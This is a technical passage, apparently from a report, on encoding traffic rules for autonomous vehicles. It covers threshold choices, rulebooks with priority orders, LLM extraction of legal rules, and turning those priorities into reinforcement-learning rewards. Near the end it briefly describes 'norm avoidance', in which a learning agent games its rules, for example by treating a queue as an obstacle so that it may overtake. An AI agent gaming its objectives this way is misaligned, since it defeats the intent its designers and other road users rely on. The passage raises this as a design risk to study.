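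First-order logic is useful for reading conditions from a scene because it can refer to "every vehicle" or "some vehicle" without naming one. R_G1 needs this because the car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) applies such rules to almost the same situation as the blocked car. A truck has stopped to unload on a French street, with a pavement on one side of the lane and a continuous line on the other. A robotic car that strictly followed the regulations would wait behind the truck until it left. The proposed program describes the scene with an ontology, a structured list of the kinds of things on a road and the relations between them, and applies rules to that list to decide when the car may cross the line. Bhuiyan and colleagues point out that the work covers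 only one traffic scenario.

### Who chooses the numbers

Laws use words such as "sufficient" and "impede" because courts can decide what they mean in each case, but a program needs their meaning fixed beforehand. Maierhofer and colleagues fix it with thresholds, which they list as user-defined parameters. The researchers choose the values, and anyone who uses the formulas can change them.

The choices can have odd results. Under section 3 of the StVO, drivers must not impede traffic by driving too slowly without good reason. In the formula, a vehicle with no slow vehicle ahead breaks this rule if it drives at least 54 km/h below the highest speed available to it. On a motorway without a speed limit, the formula uses a suggested speed of about 132 km/h, so a car may drive at 80 km/h but not at 75. The same calculation lets a lorry with a maximum speed of 80 km/h drive at 30 km/h on an open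 motorway, which a court would be unlikely to accept.

The reaction time in R_G1 matters even more. At 108 km/h, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds gives a minimum gap of about 11 metres, which the car covers in less than 0.4 seconds. A reaction time of one second gives a minimum of 32 metres, and the two-second gap that the British Highway Code advises would be 60 metres. A short reaction time may suit an automated car, but Maierhofer and colleagues used the same 0.3 seconds to check human drivers in the highD recordings. Only 63% of the vehicles complied with R_G1 throughout, and about 37% complied with all the rules tested. Because the check was yes-or-no, the figures don't show whether the other vehicles were briefly a metre too close or tailgated for the whole recording. Compliance was 100% for the rules on stopping, reversing and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles, but only because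 the relevant situations never occurred.

Lawyers can check a rule most easily while it is in everyday language, before it is turned into a formula with numbers, but even this check is rare. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) listed nine earlier publications that formalised traffic rules and found that only two took account of court decisions and feedback from lawyers.

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues worked more closely with lawyers, in a project with a law firm and a car manufacturer described in the same workshop proceedings. They set out to formalise the StVO's rules for motorway driving. Lawyers defined each term, then the terms in each definition, until the team reached things it assumed a car's sensors could recognise. The team identified more than 160 relevant rules and wrote 111 of them as formulas, using over 600 terms. It could not fully define almost 60 of these terms,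 about half of them because the legal concept was vague, so only 62% of the formulas were complete.

They handled vague wording by writing two versions of each rule, one that detects when a driver has certainly kept it and one that detects when a driver has certainly broken it. The safe-distance rule contains the word "generally", which allows for exceptions such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic. The version for certain violations therefore applies only above 10 m/s (36 km/h) and outside convoys. If a car follows another too closely at 20 km/h, neither version gives a result, and a person has to decide. This is more faithful to the law than a single threshold, but a reward function would still need a number for the undecided cases.

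The team also warns that lawyers and engineers can agree on a word but mean different things by it. An engineer might train a vision system on pictures of wheeled road vehicles, while a lawyer's definition of "vehicle" includes trams. The car could then drive too close to a tram even if the formula for the safe distance is correct.

Bhuiyan and colleagues compared their program with human judgement instead. Eight driver trainers and 24 other drivers watched videos of 40 simulated overtaking manoeuvres and decided whether each was legal. They agreed with the program 84% of the time on clear cases but 59% of the time on borderline ones, barely better than chance. The researchers had created the borderline cases by setting distances close to the program's thresholds, for example 9 or 11 metres where the threshold was 10. They regard the low agreement as a sign that such cases are truly ambiguous,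 but it may also reflect how hard it is to tell 9 metres from 11 in a video. Either way, the test offers little support for the program's specific thresholds.

### Deriving requirements with language models

Writing rules as formulas by hand is slow, and laws change. *TR2MTL* uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Manas and colleagues describe another system, which they call experimental. It retrieves the regulations that apply to a scene and has a language model interpret them for the car's planner. It also separates binding law from advice.

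Jian and colleagues report accuracy figures for their Chinese law pipeline. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection". The first task was to decide which tags apply to each provision. All the methods they compared used the same fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B. In the table, recall is the share of the correct tags that a method found, and precision is the share of its chosen tags that were correct.

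| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model without extra help | 96% | 19% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 39% | 87% |
| Model with retrieved reference passages | 93% | 40% |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 95% | 76% |

The new method leaves the model unchanged but learns a short sequence of numbers for each tag and adds it to the prompt. The other methods tended to either add wrong tags or miss correct ones. The unaided model chose far too many tags. For example, when a provision mentioned traffic lights, it often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", presumably because these usually appear together. The fine-tuned model left out many correct tags.

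These errors change where a provision applies, because the system retrieves it only if the scene contains all of its tags. A superfluous "crosswalk" tag would stop the system from applying a rule about traffic lights wherever there is no crosswalk. If a speed limit meant for roadworks lacked its roadworks tag, it could apply on every road.

The second task was to state what a driver must and must not do in 896 combinations of scene features. Jian and colleagues compared the results with requirements written by people, scoring the word overlap from 0 to 100. Their method scored 73 for mandatory behaviour and 77 for prohibited behaviour, while the best scores among the other methods were 36 and 39. The improvement is large, but word overlap is a poor measure of legal accuracy. "Do not cross the solid line" and "Do not cross the solid line unless a stationary vehicle blocks the lane" start with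 the same six words, but only the second lets a blocked car cross.

The pipeline also monitored 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China that combined real roads with virtual traffic. It flagged 85% of the systems for crossing lane markings illegally, for example by driving over double solid lines, and more than half for failing to give way when required. Experts confirmed all the results. The organisers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

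## The rulebook: ordering rules by priority

Violation scores measure how badly a trajectory breaks each rule, but they don't determine which trajectory to choose when the options break different rules. In the simplest case that Censi and colleagues describe, a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop can either hit it or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car should swerve, and nobody has to decide how many seconds across the line are as bad as one collision.

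### The definition

A rule is a function that gives every trajectory a violation score of zero or more. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, written ≤, where r ≤ s means that rule s ranks at least as high as rule r. In a preorder, every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if r ≤ s and s ≤ t, then r ≤ t. A preorder can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

Two rules can therefore stand in one of three relations, for which Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives examples:

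- One rule outranks the other (r < s), as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly.
- The rules have equal rank (r ≤ s and s ≤ r), as with staying on the drivable area and respecting the direction of a lane.
- The rules are incomparable (neither r ≤ s nor s ≤ r), as with protecting property and protecting animals.

The order of the rules produces an order of trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher rule s with s(x) < s(y). Wherever x does worse than y, it must do better on a more important rule. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) describes this as compensation. The sizes of the violations don't matter, so a tiny improvement on a higher rule makes up for any worsening on a lower one. If x is at least as good as y but not the other way round, x is strictly better. If neither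 is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not rank them.

Censi and colleagues prove that these preferences are never circular, with trajectory x better than y, y better than z and z better than x. Preferring the trajectory that does better on more rules would not guarantee this. When the rulebook ranks every pair of rules strictly, the preferences form a lexicographic order, which compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses each lower rule only to break a tie.

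A planner treats equal and incomparable rules the same way when it compares two trajectories, because doing better on one rule cannot make up for doing worse on the other. Unlike incomparable rules, equal rules have the same rules above and below them, so a designer can merge them.

### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. They use four rules and, for simplicity, score three of them as 0 or 1.

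| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: ends at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: crosses the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: crosses the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage is the highest rule and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them and are incomparable.

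Trajectory a ranks last because it does worst on blockage, the highest-priority rule. The other three rank above it even though they are all longer and c and d also leave the lane. Trajectory c ranks above d because they tie on the top three rules and c is shorter.

That leaves b and c. Squeezing past (b) is worse on clearance, and crossing (c) is worse on lane keeping. Only blockage ranks above either rule, and b and c tie on it. Since neither trajectory does better on a higher-priority rule, they stay unranked until someone decides whether clearance or lane keeping takes priority. The shorter path of b doesn't make up for its worse clearance, because path length ranks too low.

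| Order of rules, highest first | Order of trajectories, best first |
|---|---|
| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance, path length | b, c, d, a |
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping, path length | c, d, b, a |

The researchers tried both orders of lane keeping and clearance in the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. They scored clearance by how far the gap fell short of a minimum. The planned path stayed inside the lane and passed too close to the stationary vehicle when lane keeping came first, but crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

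Both orders put blockage at the top, so waiting is always the worst option. An engineer who followed the wording of the German regulations, which contain no exception for obstacles, would put the solid line above blockage. The car would then squeeze past the obstacle if it fitted and wait if it didn't. The example also has no rule about oncoming traffic, and a usable rulebook would need one near the top.

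### Changing a rulebook without undoing it

Designers rarely write a whole rulebook at once, so Censi and colleagues allow three changes: ranking a pair of rules that had no ranking, merging rules of equal rank into one, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference between trajectories. In the example, a still ranks last and c still ranks above d in both completed orders.

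Merging rules brings back numerical weights, because the merged score can be any sum of the old scores with positive weights. The choice of weights affects how the car drives. In another of the planning experiments, the car had to change lanes before a junction while a stationary vehicle was in the way. The rules against late lane changes and sharp turns had equal rank, and the planned path depended on the weight given to turning. A rulebook thus uses weights only among rules of the same rank, so no weight, however large, can override a higher rule.

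Adding a rule higher up is riskier. Suppose the rulebook puts clearance first, which makes crossing the line the best option, and a designer adds a new top rule against entering the oncoming lane while a vehicle is approaching. When a vehicle is coming, c and d break this rule and a and b do not, so squeezing past becomes the best option and even waiting beats crossing. The designer wanted this reversal but may not have wanted all the others it causes, and has to recheck every choice the old rulebook had settled. Adding the rule at the bottom would be safe but useless, because it would only decide between paths of exactly equal length.

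A rulebook is therefore easiest to extend if people write the highest-priority rules first. Censi and colleagues suggest a base rulebook for many countries, which each country then completes. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, likewise expect basic priorities to be similar across states and countries, with local legislation making them more precise. The base could contain rules on human safety, a country could add its traffic rules beneath them, and a manufacturer could add comfort rules at the bottom.

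The scheme fails if a local rule must rank between two shared ones, or if a country changes how a shared rule scores a trajectory. The British exception for stationary vehicles lowers the lane-keeping score of c from 1 to 0. Then c beats b even with lane keeping ranked above clearance, which reverses the earlier result. The proof does not cover this case because changing a score is not one of the three permitted changes.

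Rules also become harder to order as their number grows. NuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs to compare, so they sorted the rules into about a dozen groups and ranked the groups, which leaves only 66 pairs.

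### Collisions and fault

The order becomes contentious when every option ends in a collision. In a planning test by Censi and colleagues, a car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and move towards it at 1 m/s. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs about 12.9 metres to stop (9.5²/(2 × 3.5)). The violation score is the car's expected speed at impact.

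With a single rule for all collisions, the planner swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gives the car more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked collisions for which the car would be at fault above collisions that someone else causes. With this ranking, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving on the wrong side. The impact is harder, but the car is not at fault.

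One argument for this is that the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, and a car that swerves transfers the danger to that driver. But under a strict order, avoiding fault takes priority over preventing any amount of harm. Suppose a self-driving car must either scrape a parked car at walking pace or hit a cyclist who is riding on the wrong side of the road. Scraping the parked car would be the self-driving car's fault, while hitting the cyclist might not be, so a rulebook with only these two collision rules could make the car hit the cyclist.

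Ranking harm to people above fault avoids that result, and Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their example ordering. The problem returns when both options endanger people. Wongpiromsarn mentions a Tesla in Romania that swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and collided with an oncoming car. The swerve ranks above staying in the lane if the rulebook protects pedestrians before vehicle occupants, but probably below it if the rulebook puts fault first.

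Fault is also hard to compute. Courts establish it afterwards and may divide it between drivers, while a planner must determine it within a fraction of a second.

### Three places to encode an override

A designer can write an override into a rule's condition, into the priority order, or into a switch that changes the order in certain situations. The blocked lane and an ambulance on an emergency call show how much this choice matters.

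The designer could write the exception into the rule about the line, so that the rule scores zero when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the way is clear. This works for the blocked car in Britain, and the exception does not cover passing a slow tractor. However, a flat zero gives the car no reason to return promptly. *DriveJudge* (2026), which presents a dataset for evaluating driving, includes example labels in which edging across a double yellow line because of a stopped truck is reasonable but driving in the opposite lane for too long is not. The exception therefore has to end once the car has room to move back.

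For the ambulance, the designer would have to add "unless on an emergency call" to every rule it may break, such as those on red lights, speed and the correct side of the road. Any rule without these words would still bind the ambulance. The zeros would also remove its reason to drive on the correct side when that is just as quick.

The priority order handles the second problem better. If getting past an obstacle outranks the rule against crossing the line, crossing still has a positive violation score, so the car prefers a short crossing to a long one. But the order applies everywhere, so if being stuck behind a tractor or a queue at a red light counts as blockage, the car will overtake those as well. The designer has to define blockage narrowly, which only moves the conditions of the exception from one rule to another. A permanent order that puts progress above the rules of the road would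 suit an ambulance on its way to a patient, but the ambulance would also drive against the traffic when returning to the station.

A switch solves this by changing the order only during the emergency. Chang and colleagues, who sort their rules into groups, give the example of an ambulance on duty, for which they rank progress above road compliance. Their default order starts with immediate safety and then road compliance, with clearance from other road users lower down and progress near the bottom. Raising progress above road compliance would also put it above clearance, so the ambulance would pass pedestrians at any distance to save a second. Lowering road compliance below progress lets the ambulance break the same road rules but keeps clearance above progress.

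A switch can also lower the priority of the rule about the line when a program detects a blocked lane, much as the reward of Bogdoll and colleagues does. But if a car can trigger the switch by approaching an obstacle too fast, two trajectories from the same starting point may be ranked by different rule orders, and the proof that preferences cannot be circular no longer applies. The trigger should therefore be a fact that the car cannot influence, such as the parked van or the emergency call.

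A condition therefore encodes the blocked lane in Britain most faithfully, as a priority order does for cases of necessity. The ambulance case requires a switch because a single fact changes the status of many rules at once.

### How strict the order should be

The original rulebook evaluates a trajectory once everyone's movements are known. A car that is still planning can't be certain how others will move. If avoiding collisions is the top priority and no risk of collision is allowed, the blocked car will never cross the line, because the probability that a vehicle comes round the bend is never exactly zero.

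Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. Trajectories whose risk is below the threshold tie on that rule and are compared on the next one. In the main example, a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding pedestrians outranks lane keeping, which outranks both traffic flow and comfort. The car can keep going, slow down gently, brake to a stop, or keep its speed and move a metre out of its lane. The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

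In the example, a pedestrian steps out with a probability of 0.1% if the car keeps its speed and 1% if it slows gently, because some people take slowing as an invitation to cross. Slowing improves the worst-case collision score, when someone does step out, from 225 to 175, but worsens the average score from 0.225 to 1.75. With the rules in the same order, each of the four options comes out best under some choice of risk measures and thresholds, so a regulator who fixed only the order would leave much of the car's behaviour open.

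### Checking rulebooks against human judgement

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of a rulebook against human judgement. The 92 scenarios on which Chang and colleagues later tested their score definitions come from this study. Experts wrote 14 rules and ranked them without seeing the data. Sixty-five people recruited online then watched pairs of simulated drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. The researchers used the 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs to calculate a crowd preference for each pair, and trained several statistical models on these preferences.

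| Judge | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for the other pairs | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of scores) | 79.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

Without any training, the rulebook did about as well as the simple models. It could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because one option had more clearance on the left and the other had more on the right. The percentages don't show an advantage the rulebook had in one pair, where the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. It preferred hitting the vehicle, as did 29 of 34 annotators, but the logistic regression and the random forest both chose to hit the pedestrian.

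Even on the pairs where the annotators were closest to unanimous, the rulebook with its decision tree disagreed with them about 13% of the time. One disagreement closely resembles the blocked lane. The car can either pass far too close to a vehicle on its right or go slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook favored the close pass because it ranked staying on the correct side of the road higher, while all 14 annotators chose to cross slightly. Helou and colleagues suggest learning a threshold from data and ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below it.

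Changing the order removes only some of the rulebook's disagreements with the crowd. When Chang and colleagues kept immediate safety at the top and chose the best order of the other groups for each scenario, agreement rose from 81% to 86%. Since they fitted these orders to the same answers, 86% is an upper limit for reordering the groups, and the remaining disagreements must come from noise in the answers, the way the rules score a drive, or the strictness of the order. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default order favours swerving to keep a distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suspect that people consider who caused the violation, which gives some support to rules that consider fault, at least for clearance.

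In a smaller study, *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to choose between two trajectories in each of seven scenarios. Ranking the trajectories strictly by safety, then distance from the target, then path length matched 84.9% of the answers, while an equally weighted sum matched 65.1%. But putting the target ahead of safety also matched 84.9%, because no scenario made people choose between safety and getting closer to the target. The study is therefore evidence that both matter more than a short path, but it doesn't show that safety should come first.

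*DriveCritic* (2025) sought out disagreements by picking scenes in which a fixed rule-based score gave human drivers low marks for lane keeping or progress. It found that drivers with low progress were often being sensibly cautious. A single expert supplied the preferences, and because the scenes were chosen for their low marks, the result doesn't show how often such scores are wrong.

### Who should set the order

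At present, developers mostly set the priority order. Huang and colleagues, for instance, ranked the rule against driving faster than the traffic on the left last because they judged that it mainly affects traffic efficiency. Developers still face this decision when they leave some pairs of rules unranked. Wongpiromsarn (2026) points out in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that anyone can extend a rulebook to a full ranking without contradicting its existing preferences, and that the best policy under the full ranking is also optimal under the original rulebook. A planner that needs one answer will therefore use whichever full ranking its developer prefers.

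Censi and colleagues, who were developers themselves, argued that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They wanted national and global regulations to set these after an informed public debate, and manufacturers to decide the rest. Aptiv, nuTonomy's parent company, took a similar position in *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, which offers the company's structure as a guide for regulators. Aptiv had an obvious interest in regulators using its structure. Its own example shows why a company shouldn't choose these priorities. When a car has to cross a solid line to get around a double-parked truck, Aptiv lets "common practice" prevail, although the German regulations provide no such exception.

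Existing law ranks rules mostly by their source, not their importance, so it cannot simply supply the order. Surveys are a poor substitute. Helou and colleagues accepted only annotators who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, and asked them what was reasonable, not what was legal. The scenarios had no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. In one comparison, the car either changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian on the pavement or passed close by. All 14 annotators preferred passing close by, and the researchers concluded that their clearance rule might be too strict. People who mostly walk might have answered differently, and a public process would have to include them.

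Regulators could also test self-driving cars against a public rulebook. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) proposes failing a trajectory if a computer can find another one for the same situation that violates the ranked rules less. A car that crossed a solid line for six seconds would fail if it could have crossed for only four without violating any higher rule more. The method allows rules of equal rank but not rules left unranked relative to each other, so a regulator using it would first have to decide how clearance ranks against lane keeping.

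## Turning a priority order into a single reward

A rulebook ranks trajectories, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a single number, the average return. To train an agent on a rulebook, a designer must either turn the ranking into a single number or change the algorithm to handle several numbers at once.

### Adding up penalties

The simplest conversion gives each rule a weight and adds up the weighted violation scores. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a collision and 1 point per metre for driving across the solid line. The car detects the van too late to stop and needs 15 metres to get round it. The penalty is 15 points for crossing the line and 10 for hitting the van, so the agent learns to hit the van.

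With a collision penalty of 20, the car would go round the van but still crash into a lorry that takes 25 metres to pass. If no crossing can be longer than 200 metres, a penalty of 201 is large enough for every case. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this approach, with a collision penalty meant to outweigh every other objective. Dagda and colleagues instead average the scores of all the rules that apply at each moment, so a minor rule counts as much as a major one.

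A large penalty is enough only if the top rule has a yes-or-no score. If the collision score is the speed at impact, a strict order requires every reduction in speed, however small, to outweigh 200 metres across the line. The weight must exceed 2,000 points per m/s for a reduction of 0.1 m/s and 20,000 for a reduction of 0.01 m/s. The required weight keeps growing as the reduction shrinks, so no finite weight covers every reduction.

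*Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, cites a 1954 result by the economist Gerard Debreu that no function can represent the lexicographic order of two continuous scores as single real numbers. For any impact speed, such a function must give different values to a trajectory with a crossing of 0 metres and one with a crossing of 1 metre, which leaves an interval between them. Intervals for different speeds cannot overlap, because every trajectory with a lower speed beats every trajectory with a higher one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as speeds. But speed is continuous, and there are more real numbers in any range than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

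Computers store only finitely many values, so in principle a large enough weight always exists. The alternative is to score the rules more coarsely.

### A reward that preserves rank

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank trajectories only by which rules they keep. With N rules there are 2^N possible combinations. A trajectory that keeps every rule has rank 1, one that breaks only the lowest rule has rank 2, and so on down to a trajectory that breaks them all. A reward is rank-preserving if a better-ranked trajectory always receives a strictly higher reward. Their reward is:

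R = a^N·s₁ + a^(N−1)·s₂ + … + a·s_N + average robustness

Rule 1 is the most important. Each s is 1 if the trajectory keeps that rule and 0 if it breaks it, and a is any number above 2. The researchers scale each rule's robustness to lie between −a/2 and a/2, and use the average robustness to break ties between trajectories of equal rank.

They use a = 2.01, which gives three rules weights of about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The table applies these weights to the blocked car, where a rule against stopping ranks third.

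| Trajectory | No collision | Solid line | Keep moving | Reward before tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass inside the lane, with room to spare | kept | kept | kept | 14.17 |
| Wait behind the van | kept | kept | broken | 12.16 |
| Cross the line | kept | broken | kept | 10.13 |
| Hit the van and stop | broken | kept | broken | 4.04 |

The theorem holds because each weight is larger than the sum of all lower weights. The ranking of two trajectories depends on the highest-priority rule that only one of them keeps. In the worst case, the other trajectory keeps every rule below that one, and the first keeps none of them. If there are m lower rules, their weights add up to a(a^m − 1)/(a − 1). Since a − 1 is greater than 1, this sum is at most a^(m+1) − a. The higher rule has weight a^(m+1), so the trajectory that keeps it leads by at least a. The tie-break cannot cancel this lead, because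 average robustness varies by at most a and the leading trajectory has higher robustness on the deciding rule. With three rules, keeping only the top one earns 8.12 and keeping only the other two earns 6.05. The lead is 2.07, and the tie-break can reduce it by less than 2.01.

Veer and colleagues used this reward in a planner, not for learning. The planner generates 7,776 candidate trajectories, selects the one with the highest reward and refines it with a gradient method, using a version of the reward with smooth curves in place of the jumps from 0 to 1. In simulation, each plan took about 0.1 seconds, and the researchers used the same settings in every scenario. When the car was going too fast to stop behind a stationary vehicle, it changed lanes, or crossed a solid line onto the shoulder if another car occupied the next lane. When it could stop, it did, because the researchers had ranked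 the rule against crossing a solid line above the minimum speed rule.

The reward therefore reproduced the priority order along with its omissions. In the table, waiting scores about 2 points more than crossing, so the blocked car would stay behind a parked van for ever, even in Britain, where passing it is legal.

Scoring rules only as kept or broken also ignores how badly the car breaks them. Suppose a collision is unavoidable, and the car can either hit the van hard while staying in its lane or clip it gently while crossing the line. Both options break the top rule, but only the hard impact keeps the second, so it earns about 4 points more. A rulebook that scored impact speed would rank the gentle collision higher.

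### When outcomes depend on chance

The theorem compares one trajectory with another, but a learning agent maximises its average reward over many trajectories. Veer and colleagues did not have to consider this difference because they assumed the planner knows how other vehicles will move. The following arithmetic is not in their paper and leaves out the tie-break.

Suppose one policy always obeys the top and third rules but always breaks the second. It earns 8.12 + 2.01, or 10.13. Another policy always obeys the second and third rules but breaks the top one with probability p, so it earns 14.17 − 8.12p on average. The two policies earn the same when p is 4.04/8.12, or about 0.498. Below that probability the second policy earns more, so an agent trained on this reward would accept a 49% chance of a collision to avoid crossing a solid line.

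The gap in weight widens as rules get further apart in the order. In the six-rule order that Veer and colleagues used for road driving, the collision rule weighs about 16 times as much as the minimum-speed rule. An agent would accept a 6% chance of a collision to avoid a stop that is otherwise certain, which is still absurd. A larger a reduces these probabilities, though never to zero. With a = 1,000, the agent accepts only a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule to protect the next one down, but the top weight of six rules rises to 10^18.

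A strict order of averages has the opposite fault, since it never lets the blocked car enter the oncoming lane. Somebody has to decide how much risk a journey is worth. The rank-preserving reward also sets that trade-off, but through a constant that its designers chose to satisfy a theorem that doesn't address it.

### Discounting and very large weights

Discounting can reverse the priority order even when outcomes aren't random. Suppose the training program gives the whole reward at the end of each trajectory, with a discount factor of 0.997. A trajectory that keeps all three rules receives 14.17, but if it ends 51 steps later than one that breaks the lowest-priority rule, its discounted value at the start is lower. At ten steps a second, the agent would break that rule to finish about five seconds sooner.

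Giving the reward at every step brings back the problem with the weighted sum. Three steps across the line lose 12.12 points, more than the 8.12 lost in a collision that ends after one step. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for later violations. At the same discount factor, violating the top rule 233 steps from now counts for less than violating the second rule immediately.

The weights double with every added rule. NuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules, which would give the top rule a weight of about 35,000 and the bottom rule a weight of 2. A 0.01% error in the critic's estimate of a return of 35,000 is larger than the bottom rule's whole contribution. With about 26 or more rules, the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural network training rounds that contribution away. For the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues thought a city might need, the top weight would be about 4 ×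 10^60, too large for a 32-bit number. Ranking a dozen groups of rules instead would reduce the top weight to about 4,300, but the rules within each group would need weights of their own.

### Separate values for separate objectives

An agent can follow a priority order without combining the levels into a single weighted reward by learning a separate value function for each level. In each state, it keeps the actions with the best value at the top level, then the best of those at the next level, and so on. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms of this kind, along with others that adjust the policy directly by gradient steps, and proves that both kinds converge to lexicographically optimal policies.

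These policies still compare average returns at each level, so a strict version is as cautious as the one described above. Suppose the blocked car estimates the chance of a collision at 0.01% if it waits, 0.02% if it crosses the line and 1% if it squeezes past. Without a tolerance, the agent chooses to wait at the first level and never considers the others. In practice, two estimates from a neural network are almost never equal, so the choice depends only on the top objective. With a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points, waiting and crossing both remain options after the first level. If the rule about the line contains the British exception, they also tie at the second level, and the agent crosses because that makes more progress.

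In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) built tolerances into a driving agent for CARLA. One network processes the camera image and laser scan, and five smaller heads each estimate the return for one objective, in this order of priority: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Each head predicts a whole distribution of possible returns instead of an average.

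To compare actions on one objective, the program puts their returns on a common scale and builds an ideal distribution from the best return that any action offers at each percentile. It scores each action by how close its distribution is to this ideal. One action beats another if its score is better by more than a set tolerance, and lower-priority objectives cannot reverse that result. If the difference is within the tolerance, the program compares the two actions on the next objective. It uses the same filter in training, so the progress head's estimates are not based on actions that the safety objective has already excluded.

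The researchers trained agents to cross junctions without traffic lights or priority signs, and tested them at three junctions they had not seen. The table shows the percentage of successful runs in light, medium and heavy traffic.

| Agent | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 | 51.3 | 43.4 |
| Weighted sum, with as many heads as objectives | 70.4 | 53.2 | 49.8 |
| Separate objectives, averaged to choose an action | 59.4 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
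| Priority order, comparing only the worst outcomes, tolerance 0.4 | 51.8 | 27.5 | 22.4 |
| Priority order, comparing whole distributions, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3 | 58.0 | 45.5 |
| Priority order, comparing whole distributions, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6 | 67.9 | 63.7 |

The best agent collided in 35% of runs in heavy traffic, compared with 54% for the plain weighted sum. But the order alone did not produce this improvement. When the program compared actions only by their worst outcomes, the agent with the same order did far worse than the weighted sum. When the program compared whole distributions with the looser tolerance, the agent barely beat the plain weighted sum in heavy traffic and did worse than the version with more heads. The weighted sums' results also varied widely across the three training runs. Someone also has to tune the tolerance, much as they would tune a weight.

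Abouelazm and colleagues chose tolerances because strict priority can make an agent give up a lot of progress, or even stand still, for a negligible gain in clearance. They did not test a tolerance of zero, so the table does not show how serious this problem is. Their order also ranks lane keeping above progress without an exception, which would tend to keep the blocked car behind the van.

Putting rules first can also encourage what Alcaraz calls "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms, much as other agents exploit flaws in a reward. An agent that ranks compliance above everything else can gain a lot by creating a situation where a rule no longer applies. The blocked car, for example, might drive up to a queue and treat it as an obstacle.

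### Letting the weights change during the search

Planners that directly optimise trajectories face a related problem. The standard method minimises violation of the top rule, then of the next rule without making the first violation worse, and continues down the list. At each level it ignores the lower-priority rules, so it can settle on a trajectory that prevents better options later.

Penlington and colleagues use a weighted sum whose weights change during the search. All the rules influence the trajectory at the start, but the weights of the lower rules then shrink towards zero, each faster than the one above it. The weighted sum eventually ranks any two trajectories as the priority order does, although how long this takes depends on the pair. The researchers prove, under some smoothness conditions, that the search approaches points where no small change would reduce the violation of the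 top rule. The standard method has the same guarantee, which does not ensure the best result on the lower rules, or even the lowest possible violation of the top one.

How fast the weight of the lower-priority rule shrinks strongly affects how often the search finds the best solution. In a test problem with two rules, the researchers started the search from 10,000 random points. With exponential shrinking, 2.5% of the searches found the best solution. A slower schedule raised this to 73.5%, and the slowest to 100%.

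They then compared the new method with the standard one on recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The two tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. In a harder scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The car can stop behind it or change into the free lane. Changing lanes ranks higher under the rulebook because arriving on time has priority over staying in lane. The new method changed lanes in 14 of 15 variants of this scenario, while the standard method stayed behind the vehicle in all 15. The new method had the better trajectory in 13.

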